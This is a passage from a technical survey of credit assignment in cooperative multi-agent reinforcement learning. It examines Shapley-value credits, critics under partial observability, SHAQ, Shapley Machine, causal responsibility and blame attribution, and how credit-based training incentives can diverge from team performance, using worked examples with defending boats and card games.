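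The claim that the credits add up correctly on average also assumes that the estimator has the right probabilities. If state X occurred in three quarters of the runs used to train boat 1's network, the network predicts 4 instead of 3. When the two states are equally common again, the credits add up to 7 on average, but the team earns 6. The frequencies of the states can easily shift like this during training, because new policies lead the boats into different situations.

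Rescaling the credits after each run restores efficiency but breaks the one form of symmetry that still held, equal average credit for agents that contribute equally. Grabisch and Lorenzini describe a similar proposal by Granot for games with random payoffs, in which players first receive promised shares and then, once the real total is known, new payments in the same ratios. For the two boats, rescaling changes 3 and 5 to 3.75 and 6.25 in state X, and 3 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5 in state Y. The sums are now correct, but boat 1 averages 2.625 and boat 2 averages 3.375, although they contribute equally in both states.

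How much this matters depends on how the credits are used. Boat 1 chooses its action without knowing the state, so its policy can't benefit from a separate credit for each state. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for critics that estimate the value of the team's actions. A critic that is given only one agent's history learns the team's value averaged over everything that agent can't see. On average, it moves the agent's policy in the same direction as a critic that is given every agent's history. Averaged credits are therefore a much bigger problem for judging which boat did well in a single run than for training.

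### Giving the estimator the full state

In a simulator, the estimator can use the full state. It could then give both boats 5 in state X and 1 in state Y, and all four axioms would hold in each state.

Even partial information helps if the estimator uses the same information for every boat, because all the credits then come from one averaged game. They add up to the team's expected score given that information, though not to its score in the actual state. Policy training doesn't need the full state either. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that a critic can use any extra signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy's updates. In their experiments, carefully chosen signals did as well as the full state or better.

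Even the full state isn't always enough, because the boats also act on what they remember. Suppose an attacker is hidden behind the island. In one run, boat 1 saw it go there and is about to meet it on the other side. In another, boat 1 was out of range and will sail past. The state is identical in both runs, with every vessel at the same position, speed and heading, but the team will score 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If the runs are equally common, a critic that sees only the state learns a value of 0.5. Credits calculated from its scores add up to 0.5, so they satisfy efficiency for the critic's table but don't add up to the team's actual score in either run.

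Lyu and colleagues illustrate the problem with Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem in which two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Listening costs the team 2 points, and each agent then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 85%. Opening the safe door together earns 20 points, opening the tiger's door together costs 50, and opening different doors costs 100. In their example, both agents listen twice and then open the door that seems safer, choosing at random if they heard the tiger once on each side. The agents often choose different doors, so opening is worth −12.175 on average. Two rounds of listening bring the value at the start to

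−2 − 2 − 12.175 = −16.175

A critic whose only input is the tiger's position has no information about how often the agents have listened. The agents listen on two of their three steps, so the critic's estimate gives every future step a 2/3 chance of more listening. This raises the average number of listening rounds from two to three and gives listening a value of −6 − 12.175 = −18.175. The error becomes much larger once the agents have heard something. If both have heard the tiger on the left twice, opening the right-hand door is worth 19.93, so listening once more and then opening it is worth about 18. The state-based critic still gives −18.175.

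Such errors don't necessarily cancel when the algorithm updates the policies. Lyu and colleagues prove that a state-based critic can push a policy in the wrong direction on average, even if the critic has learned its values perfectly. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* calls these critics unsound for Dec-POMDPs and traces their popularity to two early methods, COMA and MADDPG. SQDDPG, the early Shapley method described above, also uses a state-based critic. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls its learned values Shapley values for Dec-POMDPs, but it also writes them as functions of the state alone.

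Giving the critic both the state and the agents' histories makes the team's value well defined, and Lyu and colleagues prove that the policy updates are then correct on average. If the critic also gives every group its correct value, the Shapley credits satisfy all four axioms for each combination of state and histories.

The critic doesn't necessarily need the whole history. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, prove that for a single agent the state and the policy's own memory are enough. By memory they mean the internal state of the policy's recurrent network. The proof follows one step of the run:

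1. The action depends on the history only through the memory.
2. The next state depends on the present state and the action.
3. The next observation depends on the next state.
4. The new memory depends on the old memory, the action and the new observation.

The same argument applies to every later step, so the rest of the history makes no difference. It also holds for a team if the critic receives every agent's memory.

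One test of this used a simulated drone that had ten seconds to get within 20 cm of another drone, using a forward-facing camera. In an open arena, a critic that received only the state did as well as one that also received the policy's memory. In an arena with a wall that could hide the target, the critic with memory did better. This fits the theory, since the state-based critic should fail only when the agent remembers something useful that the state doesn't contain. But the difference was small, and only one drone was learning.

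Giving the critic more information can also make the updates noisier. In a game that Lyu and colleagues use, two agents each see a random bit and guess the other's. The team gets 10 points if both are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. An agent can't do better than chance, so a critic that sees only that agent's history always gives its action a value of 0. A critic that sees both bits gives 10, 0 or −10 for the same decision, with a variance of 50. In general, if the critics have learned their values accurately, updates never become less noisy when the critic sees every agent's history instead of just the agent's own, or when it also sees the state.

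The theoretical ranking of critics is a poor guide to which one to use, because real critics make errors. Lyu and colleagues found that critics given both the state and histories often did best in their experiments, and they attribute this to smaller errors in learning the values. The choice of critic made little difference on most of the common benchmarks. They suggest that the agents can observe too much in these tasks for the bias to show.

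For Kim and colleagues' boats, the estimator can score whole runs of all 32 groups without a critic. If every group starts in the same state with empty memories, each builds up its own history as it sails. The axioms then hold for that starting state, apart from sampling error and errors in the reward model.

### What the evaluator can see

An evaluator who watches a replay on a map sees all ten vessels from the first second. A defender on the far side of the island can start 2.1 km from an attacker, and if it circles near its starting point, it won't detect that attacker for about half a minute. On the map the defender seems to be ignoring an obvious threat, and an evaluator who rates it poorly for this is blaming it for not responding to an attacker it could not detect.

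The map doesn't distort the credits if the evaluator judges only the result, since a landed attacker counts the same whatever the boats knew. It can distort them if the evaluator judges conduct. If this boat seems careless in every group it joins and lowers the group's score by 1 point each time, it gets −1 instead of 0, even if it made no difference to the result. Two boats that stop the same number of attackers would get different credits if only the one with the shorter sensor range looks careless.

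A replay can also show too little. If it leaves out radio messages, the scout seems to drift while the interceptor does all the work, and an evaluator who labels individual boats will probably mark the scout as poor. Drawing each boat's sensor range on the map and listing the messages it received would help prevent both mistakes. The evaluator could also answer separate questions about how the run turned out and whether each boat acted sensibly on what it knew.

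### Responsibility and what an agent knew

The second of those questions has a formal counterpart in research on causation. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies which actions caused a particular outcome and how responsible each agent was for it. The paper represents the run as a set of equations in which random events are fixed inputs. This makes it possible to change an action, keep the random events the same and calculate what would have happened. The model also records each agent's information state, which is everything the agent bases its decision on.

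Under the traditional test, a set of actions caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without them and no smaller set passes the test. Triantafyllou and colleagues show how this goes wrong when agents react to events. In their example, an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water and does so at the first. The assassin's policy is to use the second chance if the water isn't poisoned yet, so preventing the death requires changing both decisions. The test therefore counts "did not poison the water at the second chance" as part of the cause of death, even though the assassin held back only because the water was already poisoned.

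An influential alternative by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl can hold some actions fixed as they actually happened. This gives a sensible answer for the water but fails in another case. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, the assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there too, the victim survives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. But the assassin would have seen the antidote go into the wine and poisoned the water instead.

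Triantafyllou and colleagues' own definition starts from a set of actions that passes the but-for test and divides it in two:

- An action is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the changed run as it had in the real one.
- An action is part of the contingency, meaning the circumstances we have to assume, if the agent would have had different information.

In the first story, poisoning at the first chance is the cause, and holding back at the second is the contingency. In the second story, the assassin's choice is a cause and the bodyguard's isn't.

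Suppose boat 1 goes north, and boat 2 sees this and goes south. Both arrive too late, but they would have stopped both attackers if each had gone the other way. If boat 2 always takes the side that boat 1 leaves open, changing boat 1's decision is enough to save the island, because boat 2 would have seen the change and gone north. Boat 1's decision alone is then the cause, although on a map both boats seem to have made the wrong choice.

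A method by Hana Chockler and Halpern turns causes into degrees of responsibility. For each cause, it divides the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency, then takes the highest result. The assassin who would have used the second chance gets 1/2, while one who would have given up after the first gets 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the more persistent assassin gets less responsibility. Their version doesn't count the agent's own actions in the contingency, so both assassins get 1. It also takes a weighted average over all the causes instead of the highest value. Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, so unlike Shapley credits, they don't divide a total among the agents.

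The comparison of the definitions used a card game between two teams of two. In each round, the team with the higher total wins a prize card. The two agents under study followed fixed, hand-written rules, and the analysis covered 50 games that they failed to win for each deck size from four to eight cards. With six cards, the agents make 12 decisions between them. In at least half of those games, the Halpern–Pearl definition counted two or more actions as part of a cause even though the agent would have had different information, and the but-for test counted three or more such actions.

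Correcting the two older definitions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a maximum of 50% to 112%, depending on how the method turned causes into responsibility. These figures add the changes for both agents, so the highest possible value is 200%. Each figure comes from the game with the largest change, so they show how unfair the older definitions can be rather than how unfair they usually are. The experiment involved no human judges, so it doesn't show how often people make the same mistakes.

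The choice of weights affects how responsibility is divided, even when everyone agrees on the causes. In one five-card game that ended 0–0, there were 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative action and a contingency. The first agent bore most of the responsibility when the method counted each cause once, but responsibility shifted towards the second agent as the method took more of the alternatives and contingencies into account.

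Finding the causes means searching sets of alternative actions, and the number of sets grows very quickly with the length of the game. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, replaced the exhaustive search with a tree search that uses a limited budget on promising sets. In three team card games, the tree search almost always came closer to the exact degrees of responsibility than random search, exhaustive search with the same budget, or simplified versions of itself.

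The 2022 experiment also assumed that the analyst knew every random factor in the game. When these factors can't be determined from the record of a game, the newer method samples values that fit the record, calculates the responsibilities for each sample and averages the results. If many different values fit the record, the average can be far from the true responsibilities even with unlimited computation. Boat 1's credit of 3 has the same weakness because it is also an average over missing information, which can't recover what happened in a particular run.

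## Methods that build the axioms into the value functions

All the credits so far were computed from scores for groups of agents, so any errors in those scores carried over to the credits. Another approach gives each agent its own value function and uses training that forces these functions to satisfy the axioms. If that worked, nobody would need to decide what an absent boat does or score groups that the evaluator never saw. The two most developed methods of this kind are SHAQ and Shapley Machine. Jianhong Wang, the first author of the SQDDPG paper, led the work on both.

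### A separate game for each state

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, define a cooperative game for each state of the environment. A coalition's score is the discounted reward it can expect from that state onwards if its members use the best policies for that coalition. No coalition scores below 0, and two separate coalitions never score more apart than they do together. When agent i joins coalition S, its marginal contribution is

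(best score of S with i, given i's policy) − (best score of S without i)

where "best" refers to the policies of the members of S. The average of these contributions, with the usual Shapley weights, is the agent's Markov Shapley value. In boat terms, the absent boat is not in the water and the others retrain.

Wang and colleagues prove four properties:

- An agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
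- If each agent uses the policy that maximises its own credit, the credits add up to the score of the best possible team.
- Under those policies, symmetric agents get equal credit.
- The credit reflects the agent's contribution, which is true by definition because it is an average of marginal contributions.

The list doesn't include additivity. When two criteria are added together, the credits for the combined criterion generally won't equal the sum of the credits for each, as with the swarms retrained for each rule.

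The efficiency proof also makes the strong assumption that one policy is best for an agent in every coalition it might join. The paper supports this with a numerical example in which the same actions maximise both of an agent's possible contributions, but boats can easily violate it. Suppose a boat alone scores 1 by staying in the middle and 0 by chasing an attacker, while two boats score 4 if both chase and 2 otherwise. A boat that chases adds 0 to the empty coalition and 4 − 1 = 3 to the other boat, so its average credit is 1.5. A boat that stays adds 1 in both cases, so its credit is 1. The best credits for the two boats therefore add up to 3, but the best team scores 4.

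Even when the assumption holds, efficiency guarantees that the credits add up to the team's score only under the best policies, so the two may differ before training has found those policies. Suppose two boats together score 2 if at least one guards the north and 0 if both guard the south, while a boat alone always scores 0. When both guard the south, the method still calculates each boat's contribution as if the other were guarding the north. Each boat gets a credit of 1, so the credits add up to 2 although the team scores 0.

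Wang and colleagues also prove that the best credits lie in the core, meaning that no group could earn more alone than its members receive in total. But their proof also applies the condition on separate coalitions to overlapping ones. That requires a stronger property, convexity, under which an agent adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it. Without convexity, the result can fail. In the earlier game where any two of three boats can hold the island for a score of 1, each boat's Shapley value is 1/3. Two boats then get 2/3 between them, although they could earn 1 without the third.

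### How SHAQ learns

SHAQ doesn't calculate these contributions. It gives each agent a network that estimates the value of its actions, and trains the networks to reduce the error

reward + γ × (sum of the agents' best values at the next step) − (sum of δᵢ × the value of agent i's action)

where γ is the discount factor. The multiplier δᵢ is 1 if the agent took the action it values most. Otherwise a separate network supplies a multiplier of at least 1. For example, suppose that at the last step the reward is 5, boat 1 takes its best action, worth 3, and boat 2 takes a worse one, worth 2, with a multiplier of 1.1. The error is 5 − 3 − 2.2 = −0.2, so training lowers the estimates slightly.

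SHAQ sets an agent's multiplier by sampling ten coalitions the agent could join and averaging the action values of each coalition's members. No coalition acts without the rest of the team, so these averages give no information about how a smaller team would perform. On one StarCraft map, the multiplier settled at about 1.10. If every multiplier were 1, SHAQ would match Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition networks, which fit the team's value with a plain sum of the agents' action values.

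A plain sum doesn't determine the individual values, and SQDDPG has the same problem. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) shows that the best fit leaves a free term in each agent's value. These terms cancel in the total and don't affect which action each agent prefers.

Wang and colleagues choose one of their equation's many solutions, in which each agent gets an equal share of the team's value if all agents act optimally, regardless of role. They call this extremely fair, and acknowledge in a footnote that other solutions exist. But equal shares match the Shapley value only if the agents contribute equally. In the earlier example, the scout without a radio link is a null player, so its Shapley credit is 0 and the interceptor's is 1, while equal shares would give each of them 0.5.

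The derivation has trouble with dummies for another reason. It assumes that

agent i's credit = wᵢ × (team's value) − bᵢ

with every wᵢ positive, no bᵢ negative, and the sum of bᵢ/wᵢ equal to zero. The purpose of bᵢ is to let a dummy have zero credit in a team that earns something. But terms that are never negative can add up to zero only if each of them is zero. Every bᵢ is therefore zero, and an agent with zero credit implies a team with zero value.

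SHAQ did well on the benchmarks of its time. In a grid world where eight predators had to capture prey in pairs and lost points for trying alone, it solved the task at every penalty tested. It outperformed all the methods it was compared with on five of six difficult StarCraft maps. In one example, its values ranked agents sensibly, with about 4.2 for two predators capturing a prey, 3.2 for two that were next to one but didn't try, and 2.7 for two that were far away. Well-trained agents had nearly equal values, which Wang and colleagues cite as confirmation of the theory. But on a simple map with three identical units, the three other methods they examined also produced nearly equal values, without using Shapley theory.

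The theory assumes that agents see the full state, but the implementation uses each agent's history. Wang later extended the game to partial observability by replacing the state with a shared belief about it.

### Turning three axioms into a training algorithm

In *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Wang and colleagues present Shapley Machine, an algorithm for teams in which it controls only some of the agents. The others follow policies trained elsewhere, and the mix of agents changes from one episode to the next. A fully controlled team is a special case.

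Researchers give two main reasons for working from the axioms instead of the Shapley formula. First, it avoids training critics to value many coalitions, which tends to be unstable. Second, it makes each axiom a separate part of the algorithm, so a designer can remove one and see whether performance suffers. This is useful because an axiom that makes sense for dividing money may not help in training boats.

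Efficiency becomes a change to the reward. Each agent has a value estimate V, and agent i receives

R − sum over the other agents j of [Vⱼ(now) − γ × Vⱼ(next)]

where R is the team's reward. The bracket is the part of the reward that agent j's estimates already account for, so agent i gets what is left. A separate penalty discourages any gap between the sum of the agents' values and the team's return.

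Symmetry becomes a matter of network design. All agents share one value network, and relabelling the agents should only relabel their values.

Linearity, which is additivity plus scaling, takes more explanation. An agent can update a value estimate using the next reward plus the estimated value of the state after it, or the next three rewards plus the estimated value of the state after those. These sums are called the 1-step and 3-step returns. TD(λ), a common method, averages returns of all lengths, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each extra step. Truncated TD(λ) stops at m steps and gives the m-step return all the remaining weight.

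Shapley Machine sets m to the number of non-empty coalitions, which is 7 for three agents. It uses the dividends described earlier to express any game as a sum of blocks, one for each coalition. Wang and colleagues rescale each block to equal the full team's value when its members are present, and move its dividend into a weight. Every block then has the same value when the full team is present. The n-step returns also have the same expected value if the estimates are correct, so Wang and colleagues match the smallest coalition with the 1-step return and continue up to the full team. They motivate this order by arguing that estimates get noisier both as coalitions grow and as returns get longer.

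The algorithm then uses the ordinary TD(λ) weights instead of the dividends. With λ = 0.85, the setting for the three-agent task, the two sets of weights for the three-boat game are:

| Coalition | Length of its return | Weight in Shapley Machine | Dividend ÷ team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 step | 0.150 | 0.50 |
| B | 2 steps | 0.128 | 0.50 |
| C | 3 steps | 0.108 | −0.25 |
| A and B | 4 steps | 0.092 | −0.50 |
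| A and C | 5 steps | 0.078 | 0 |
| B and C | 6 steps | 0.067 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 7 steps | 0.377 | 0.75 |

The weights in the third column would be the same for any three-agent game. If they were the dividends, the Shapley credits would be 1.44 for A, 1.33 for B and 1.23 for C, and A would get more than B only because A is listed first.

The paper's main theorem is that Shapley Machine's values satisfy efficiency, symmetry and linearity, and are therefore the Shapley values for Dec-POMDPs.

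### Whether the conditions single out the Shapley value

Equal division also satisfies these three conditions, and only the dummy axiom excludes it. Wang and colleagues reply that the blocks already contain this axiom. This is true of the blocks, because the block for A gives all its credit to A, but the algorithm doesn't keep this information.

The blocks for A and for all three boats, both scaled to 4, each score 4 when every boat is out. When only A is out, the first scores 4 and the second 0. The Shapley credits are 4, 0 and 0 in the first game and 1.33 each in the second. The derivation replaces both games with returns that estimate the full team's value, then applies linearity as if the games were the same. But linearity applies to whole games, and two games can agree on the full team and differ for every other group. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version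 of the work, states that it considers only the value of the full team.

The uniqueness theorem concerns a rule that divides the team's score in every possible game. In the three-boat game, the Shapley credits are 2, 2 and 0. Credits of 1, 1 and 2 also add up to 4 and treat A and B alike. A rule that gave these credits would break an axiom in some game, but we could detect the violation only from other games or the scores of smaller groups, which we don't observe during training.

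The problem also arises without negative scores, which the three-boat game has but the paper excludes. Suppose one boat scores 1 alone, another scores 2, and together they score 4. All three dividends are positive, and the Shapley credits are 1.5 and 2.5. Credits of 2 and 2 also satisfy the training conditions.

We can check this in the learning rule. An agent's value moves in proportion to its error, which for a 1-step return is its adjusted reward plus γ × Vᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now). Substituting the adjusted reward gives

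error for agent i = R + γ × (sum of all the agents' values next) − (sum of all the agents' values now)

The right-hand side is the same for every agent. The error for a longer return is a discounted sum of these 1-step errors, so it and any weighted average over return lengths are also the same for every agent. The linearity step therefore provides no way to distinguish one agent's contribution from another's.

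Suppose the three boats play a single step with a team reward of 4, and we store each boat's value as a separate number. Since all three numbers always change by the same amount, the starting values decide the result:

| Starting values for A, B and C | Final values |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 |
| 0, 0, −2 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |

A neural network that reads each boat's history would behave less simply, but the errors still wouldn't favour the Shapley value over other divisions with the same total.

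The experiments used a much weaker version of the efficiency condition. Early value estimates can be very inaccurate, so Wang and colleagues multiplied the amount subtracted from the reward by 0.01. In the three-agent task, the penalty on the sum had a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary value error. If we put these settings into the single-step example and ignore the algorithm's rescaling of rewards, each boat's value settles at 3.78, close to the whole team's score of 4, and the values total 11.3. The full subtraction makes the values add up to 4 but leaves the division among the boats arbitrary.

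Partial observation is another obstacle, because values based on different histories can't generally add up to the right total in every state, as the two-state example showed. Symmetry isn't guaranteed either, because the shared network takes each agent's ID number as input and so can give different values to two agents with identical histories.

### Superadditive games can have negative dividends

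Shapley Machine's weights are always positive. Wang and colleagues justify this by claiming that dividends are never negative in a superadditive game, where disjoint groups never do worse by joining. They check the claim for a pair of agents, where it is correct because the dividend is exactly what the two gain by working together.

With three agents, a superadditive game can have a negative dividend. Suppose every pair scores 1, the trio scores 1 and single agents score 0. This game is superadditive, but each pair has a dividend of 1, so the trio's dividend is 1 − 3 = −2. In one of the paper's benchmarks, which resembles this game, three pursuers chase one evader, and a capture needs at least two of them. If any two could always capture the evader, a single capture would produce these scores.

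Conversely, if no dividend is negative, the game is superadditive. Positive weights therefore describe a narrower class than the paper intends. They exclude cases where a third agent duplicates what two can already do, and credit assignment must handle these cases to avoid rewarding unnecessary agents.

Wang and colleagues also argue that considering only superadditive games loses no generality, because we can convert any game into one. The conversion lets each group split into separate teams and add up their scores. In the three-boat game, A and B cross paths when they go out together and score 2, but as separate teams they would score 2 + 2 = 4. The conversion changes the Shapley credits from 2, 2 and 0 to 2.33, 2.33 and −0.67. The new game omits the crossing penalty, although A and B are in the same water and would still cross.

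### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Machine on the pursuit task and on four StarCraft battles with teams of three, five, eight and ten. They added it to two base algorithms, IPPO and POAM. POAM also learns to predict what teammates will do. The uncontrolled teammates were trained with five older algorithms. Each version trained for 20 million steps with five random seeds, and each evaluation used 128 episodes per seed.

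The main comparison was with Banzhaf Machine, which drops efficiency. It gives every agent the full team reward but keeps the truncated returns and shared network. In the single-step example, each boat would therefore get a value of 4, while the actual Banzhaf values are 1.75, 1.75 and −0.25. In 2025, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the Banzhaf value isn't the only rule that satisfies additivity and symmetry. The experiment compares training with and without a small adjustment to the reward and a weak penalty, not two ways of dividing credit, despite the name Banzhaf Machine.

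At least one of the two machines did better than its base algorithm, or matched it where the machine and the base algorithm were identical. Shapley Machine beat Banzhaf Machine in most tasks, sometimes narrowly. With IPPO as the base, the two were level in the pursuit task and the three-agent battle, and Shapley Machine did worse in the ten-agent battle.

Performance also depended on how many steps the returns covered, and stopping at the number of coalitions worked well. This is weak evidence for the link with coalitions, because the length of the returns affects the balance between noise and bias in any reinforcement learning problem, including one with a single agent. Other lengths also did as well or better in some tasks. In the five-agent battle, stopping at 31 steps or at 70 made almost no difference, because the weights beyond 31 were close to zero.

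For the two largest teams, the number of coalitions exceeded the length of an episode, so the algorithm used the episode length instead. The paper describes 120 steps as close to the 127 coalitions in the eight-agent battle, but eight agents form 255 non-empty coalitions, and ten form 1,023, not the 511 it gives. Banzhaf Machine is the same as the base algorithm in these two battles, so they provide no evidence about truncating the returns.

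When teammates came from a familiar training algorithm but a different random seed, Shapley Machine with POAM did better than Banzhaf Machine and plain POAM in every task except the ten-agent battle. When the teammates' algorithm was new to the agents, Banzhaf Machine did about as well as Shapley Machine or better in most cases, and its advantage was clearer with IPPO. Dropping the efficiency axiom can therefore help with new types of agent. One possible reason is that the adjusted reward depends on value estimates for the teammates seen in training, which may make the policies too specialised. The confidence intervals were wide, partly because the results average over different numbers of controlled agents.

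Training could also become unstable without coalition critics. Each agent's adjusted reward contains the estimates for all its teammates, so prediction errors can accumulate as the team grows. In the eight- and ten-agent battles, the adjusted rewards fluctuated and training became unstable. Limiting how far the value estimates could move in one update helped POAM, but IPPO remained unstable.

These experiments all measure team performance, and none compares the learned values with Shapley credits calculated from group scores. The pursuit task has only three pursuers, so the comparison would require scores for eight groups. The training data contain a partial substitute for those scores, because they include teams in which uncontrolled agents replace one or more controlled ones. Comparing the scores of those teams would give real marginal contributions for swapping one policy for another,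 but the algorithm uses each team's score only to train the values of the agents in that team.

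## Training agents on the credits: incentives and measured results

Once we have a credit for each boat, a training algorithm can use it in three ways:

- as a bonus at the end of the run, multiplied by a weight λ and added to the original reward, which is how Kim and colleagues used their learned scores. The boat then maximises its original return plus λ times its credit.
- as the whole reward, in which case the boat maximises its credit alone.
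- as the advantage, in place of G − b in the policy-gradient formula. The credit then directly sets how much more or less likely each action becomes.

In all three cases, a boat learns only from how its credit varies with its actions. If we calculate the credits once and give a boat 1.5 after every run, it learns nothing about defending the island, because its credit is the same whatever it does. We have to recalculate the credit after each run, using that run's score as the full team's score.

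The Shapley formula gives the full team's score a weight of 1/5 in a team of five. If the other 31 scores, which belong to the smaller groups, come from separate runs, the boat's actions in the full team's run can't affect them. Like the baseline b, they then change the noise in the boat's update but not its average. The average update therefore points in the same direction as if the boat had received the team's score, but is a fifth of the size.

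The direction can change if the boat's actions also affect the other scores. This happens if training updates the boat using its runs in smaller groups, or if a critic estimates the value of the boat's latest action in every group, as in SQDDPG. The boat then learns to maximise its whole Shapley credit, which includes what it would achieve in teams that are never deployed.

### When a higher credit means a lower team score

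In a made-up case, a team of two boats is scored by the number of attackers it stops. Boat A can either stop attackers itself or wear down as many as possible and leave boat B to stop them.

| | A stops attackers | A wears them down |
|---|---|---|
| Score with no boats | 0 | 0 |
| Score with A | 2 | 0 |
| Score with B | 1 | 1 |
| Score with A and B | 3 | 4 |
| **A's Shapley credit** | 2 | 1.5 |
| **B's Shapley credit** | 1 | 2.5 |
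| **A's leave-one-out credit** | 2 | 3 |

Wearing the attackers down is better for the team, but it lowers A's Shapley credit, because half of that credit depends on how A does alone. If A maximises its own credit, the team stops three attackers instead of four. With two boats, this conflict arises whenever a change lowers A's solo score by more than it raises the team's.

Leave-one-out credit avoids the conflict. A's credit is the team's score minus B's solo score, which doesn't depend on what A does, so A's credit and the team's score rise by the same amount.

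That guarantee fails if A can influence the score we subtract. Suppose we score the team without A by deleting A's track from the recording instead of running B alone. If A radioed B to stay away from the attackers, B still stays away in the edited recording, so the team seems to do badly without A and A's credit rises. Training could therefore teach A to make its teammates less useful.

Shapley credit also stays aligned with the team's score if absent boats draw new actions from their own current policies. Let Q(a, b) be the expected team score when A takes action a and B takes action b. A's credit is

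½ × [Q(a, b) − average over A's actions, with b fixed] + ½ × [average over B's actions, with a fixed − average over both]

B's real action b is also a random draw from B's policy. Averaged over many runs, each bracket therefore equals the ordinary advantage, which is the average score when A takes action a minus the average score overall. The argument works for any number of boats that choose their actions independently. As with COMA, though, every boat's credit averages zero, so the credits can't be used to rank the boats.

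### Blame and performance monotonicity

Triantafyllou and colleagues studied this conflict in terms of blame. They divide the team's shortfall, which is the best return it could achieve minus the return it gets. A group's score is how much its members could improve the team's return by switching to their best policies while the other agents keep theirs.

The Shapley value is provably the only way of dividing blame that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. Contribution monotonicity is Young's strong monotonicity applied to blame.

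Performance monotonicity is a different condition. If an agent switches to a policy that gives the team an equal or higher return, and the other agents keep their policies, its blame must not rise. The Shapley value violates this condition in a game where two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2 and the team receives these rewards:

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
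| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

At first both agents choose 0 and the team gets nothing. Either could raise the reward to 2 by choosing 2, so they are symmetric and each receives a blame of 1, half of the shortfall.

Agent 1 then switches to 1, which raises the reward to 0.9 and cuts the shortfall to 1.1. The reward is now 0.9 whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 becomes a null player with no blame. Agent 1's blame rises to the full 1.1, even though its switch helped the team.

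These figures follow from efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom alone, so any method that satisfies performance monotonicity must violate at least one of those three axioms.

The simplest alternative is to blame each agent for the improvement it could make by itself. Agent 1's blame then falls from 2 to 1.1, the same amount by which the team's reward rises. This method satisfies performance monotonicity but not efficiency, because in the original situation it gives the two agents a total blame of 4 for a shortfall of 2.

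Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. They call an agent pivotal if it adds to the possible improvement of at least one group. For every group, the method divides the possible improvement equally among the pivotal members, then averages the results over all non-empty groups:

blame of a pivotal agent = 1 / (2ⁿ − 1) × sum over its groups of [possible improvement ÷ number of pivotal members]

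Agents that aren't pivotal get zero blame. In the example, agent 1's blame is (2 + 2/2) / 3 = 1 before the switch and (1.1 + 1.1) / 3 = 0.73 afterwards. The total blame never exceeds the shortfall, but it can be lower. After the switch, 0.37 of the 1.1 shortfall remains unassigned.

Average participation guarantees performance monotonicity only while the same agents remain pivotal. If we change the 0.9s in the table to 0.1, agent 1's switch still helps the team, but its blame rises from 1 to (1.9 + 1.9) / 3 = 1.27.

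### Blame when the policies are uncertain

An analyst may have to estimate the agents' policies from recordings. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't get more blame merely because the analyst is unsure of its policy or the other agents' policies. They call this Blackstone consistency, after William Blackstone's principle that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer.

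The cautious method gives each agent the lowest blame implied by any set of policies that fits the available information. This minimum is difficult to find, so in practice the method uses a lower bound. For each group, it takes the lowest plausible score with the agent and subtracts the highest plausible score without the agent.

In their tests, using a single best guess of the policies often gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The cautious method never overblamed an agent, but it left more of the shortfall unassigned as uncertainty grew. With four agents, it took about 92 seconds, compared with 2 seconds when the policies were known. It also weakens incentives, because agents that receive too little blame have less reason to improve.

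To test performance monotonicity, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a grid in which one agent steers towards a goal and another can override its moves for a small penalty. The second agent planned its overrides using a model of the first, whose accuracy the researchers varied. The second agent's blame should be lowest when the model is correct, because its policy is then best for the team. This held for average participation and for blaming each agent for its own possible improvement, but not for the Shapley or Banzhaf methods. The conflict can therefore arise in an ordinary sequential task as well as in a game designed to produce it.

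Another task required one to four agents to change their behaviour together before the team could do better. When it required two, no agent could improve the result alone, so blaming each agent for the improvement it could have made by itself gave everyone zero. Shapley blame always added up to the whole shortfall, which helps explain a failure but doesn't show an individual agent how to fix it. Training one agent at a time on leave-one-out credit or on the team's score has the same problem if no individual change raises that score.

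### Dividing credit among one agent's actions

The conflict between an agent's share and the total disappears if one agent receives all the shares. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, the players are a single agent's successive actions. The method replaces some of these actions and simulates the result. While the simulated run is in the same state as the real one, it reuses the agent's other actions, and it also reuses random events if the action is the same. After the runs diverge, it draws new actions and events. Much of the luck therefore cancels out when we compare the two returns.

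By the efficiency axiom, the credits add up to the real return minus the return when a baseline policy chooses every action. If the baseline is fixed, the agent can't affect the return we subtract, so maximising the total credit is the same as maximising the return. The paper's main theorem is that replacing the rewards with these credits preserves the best policy.

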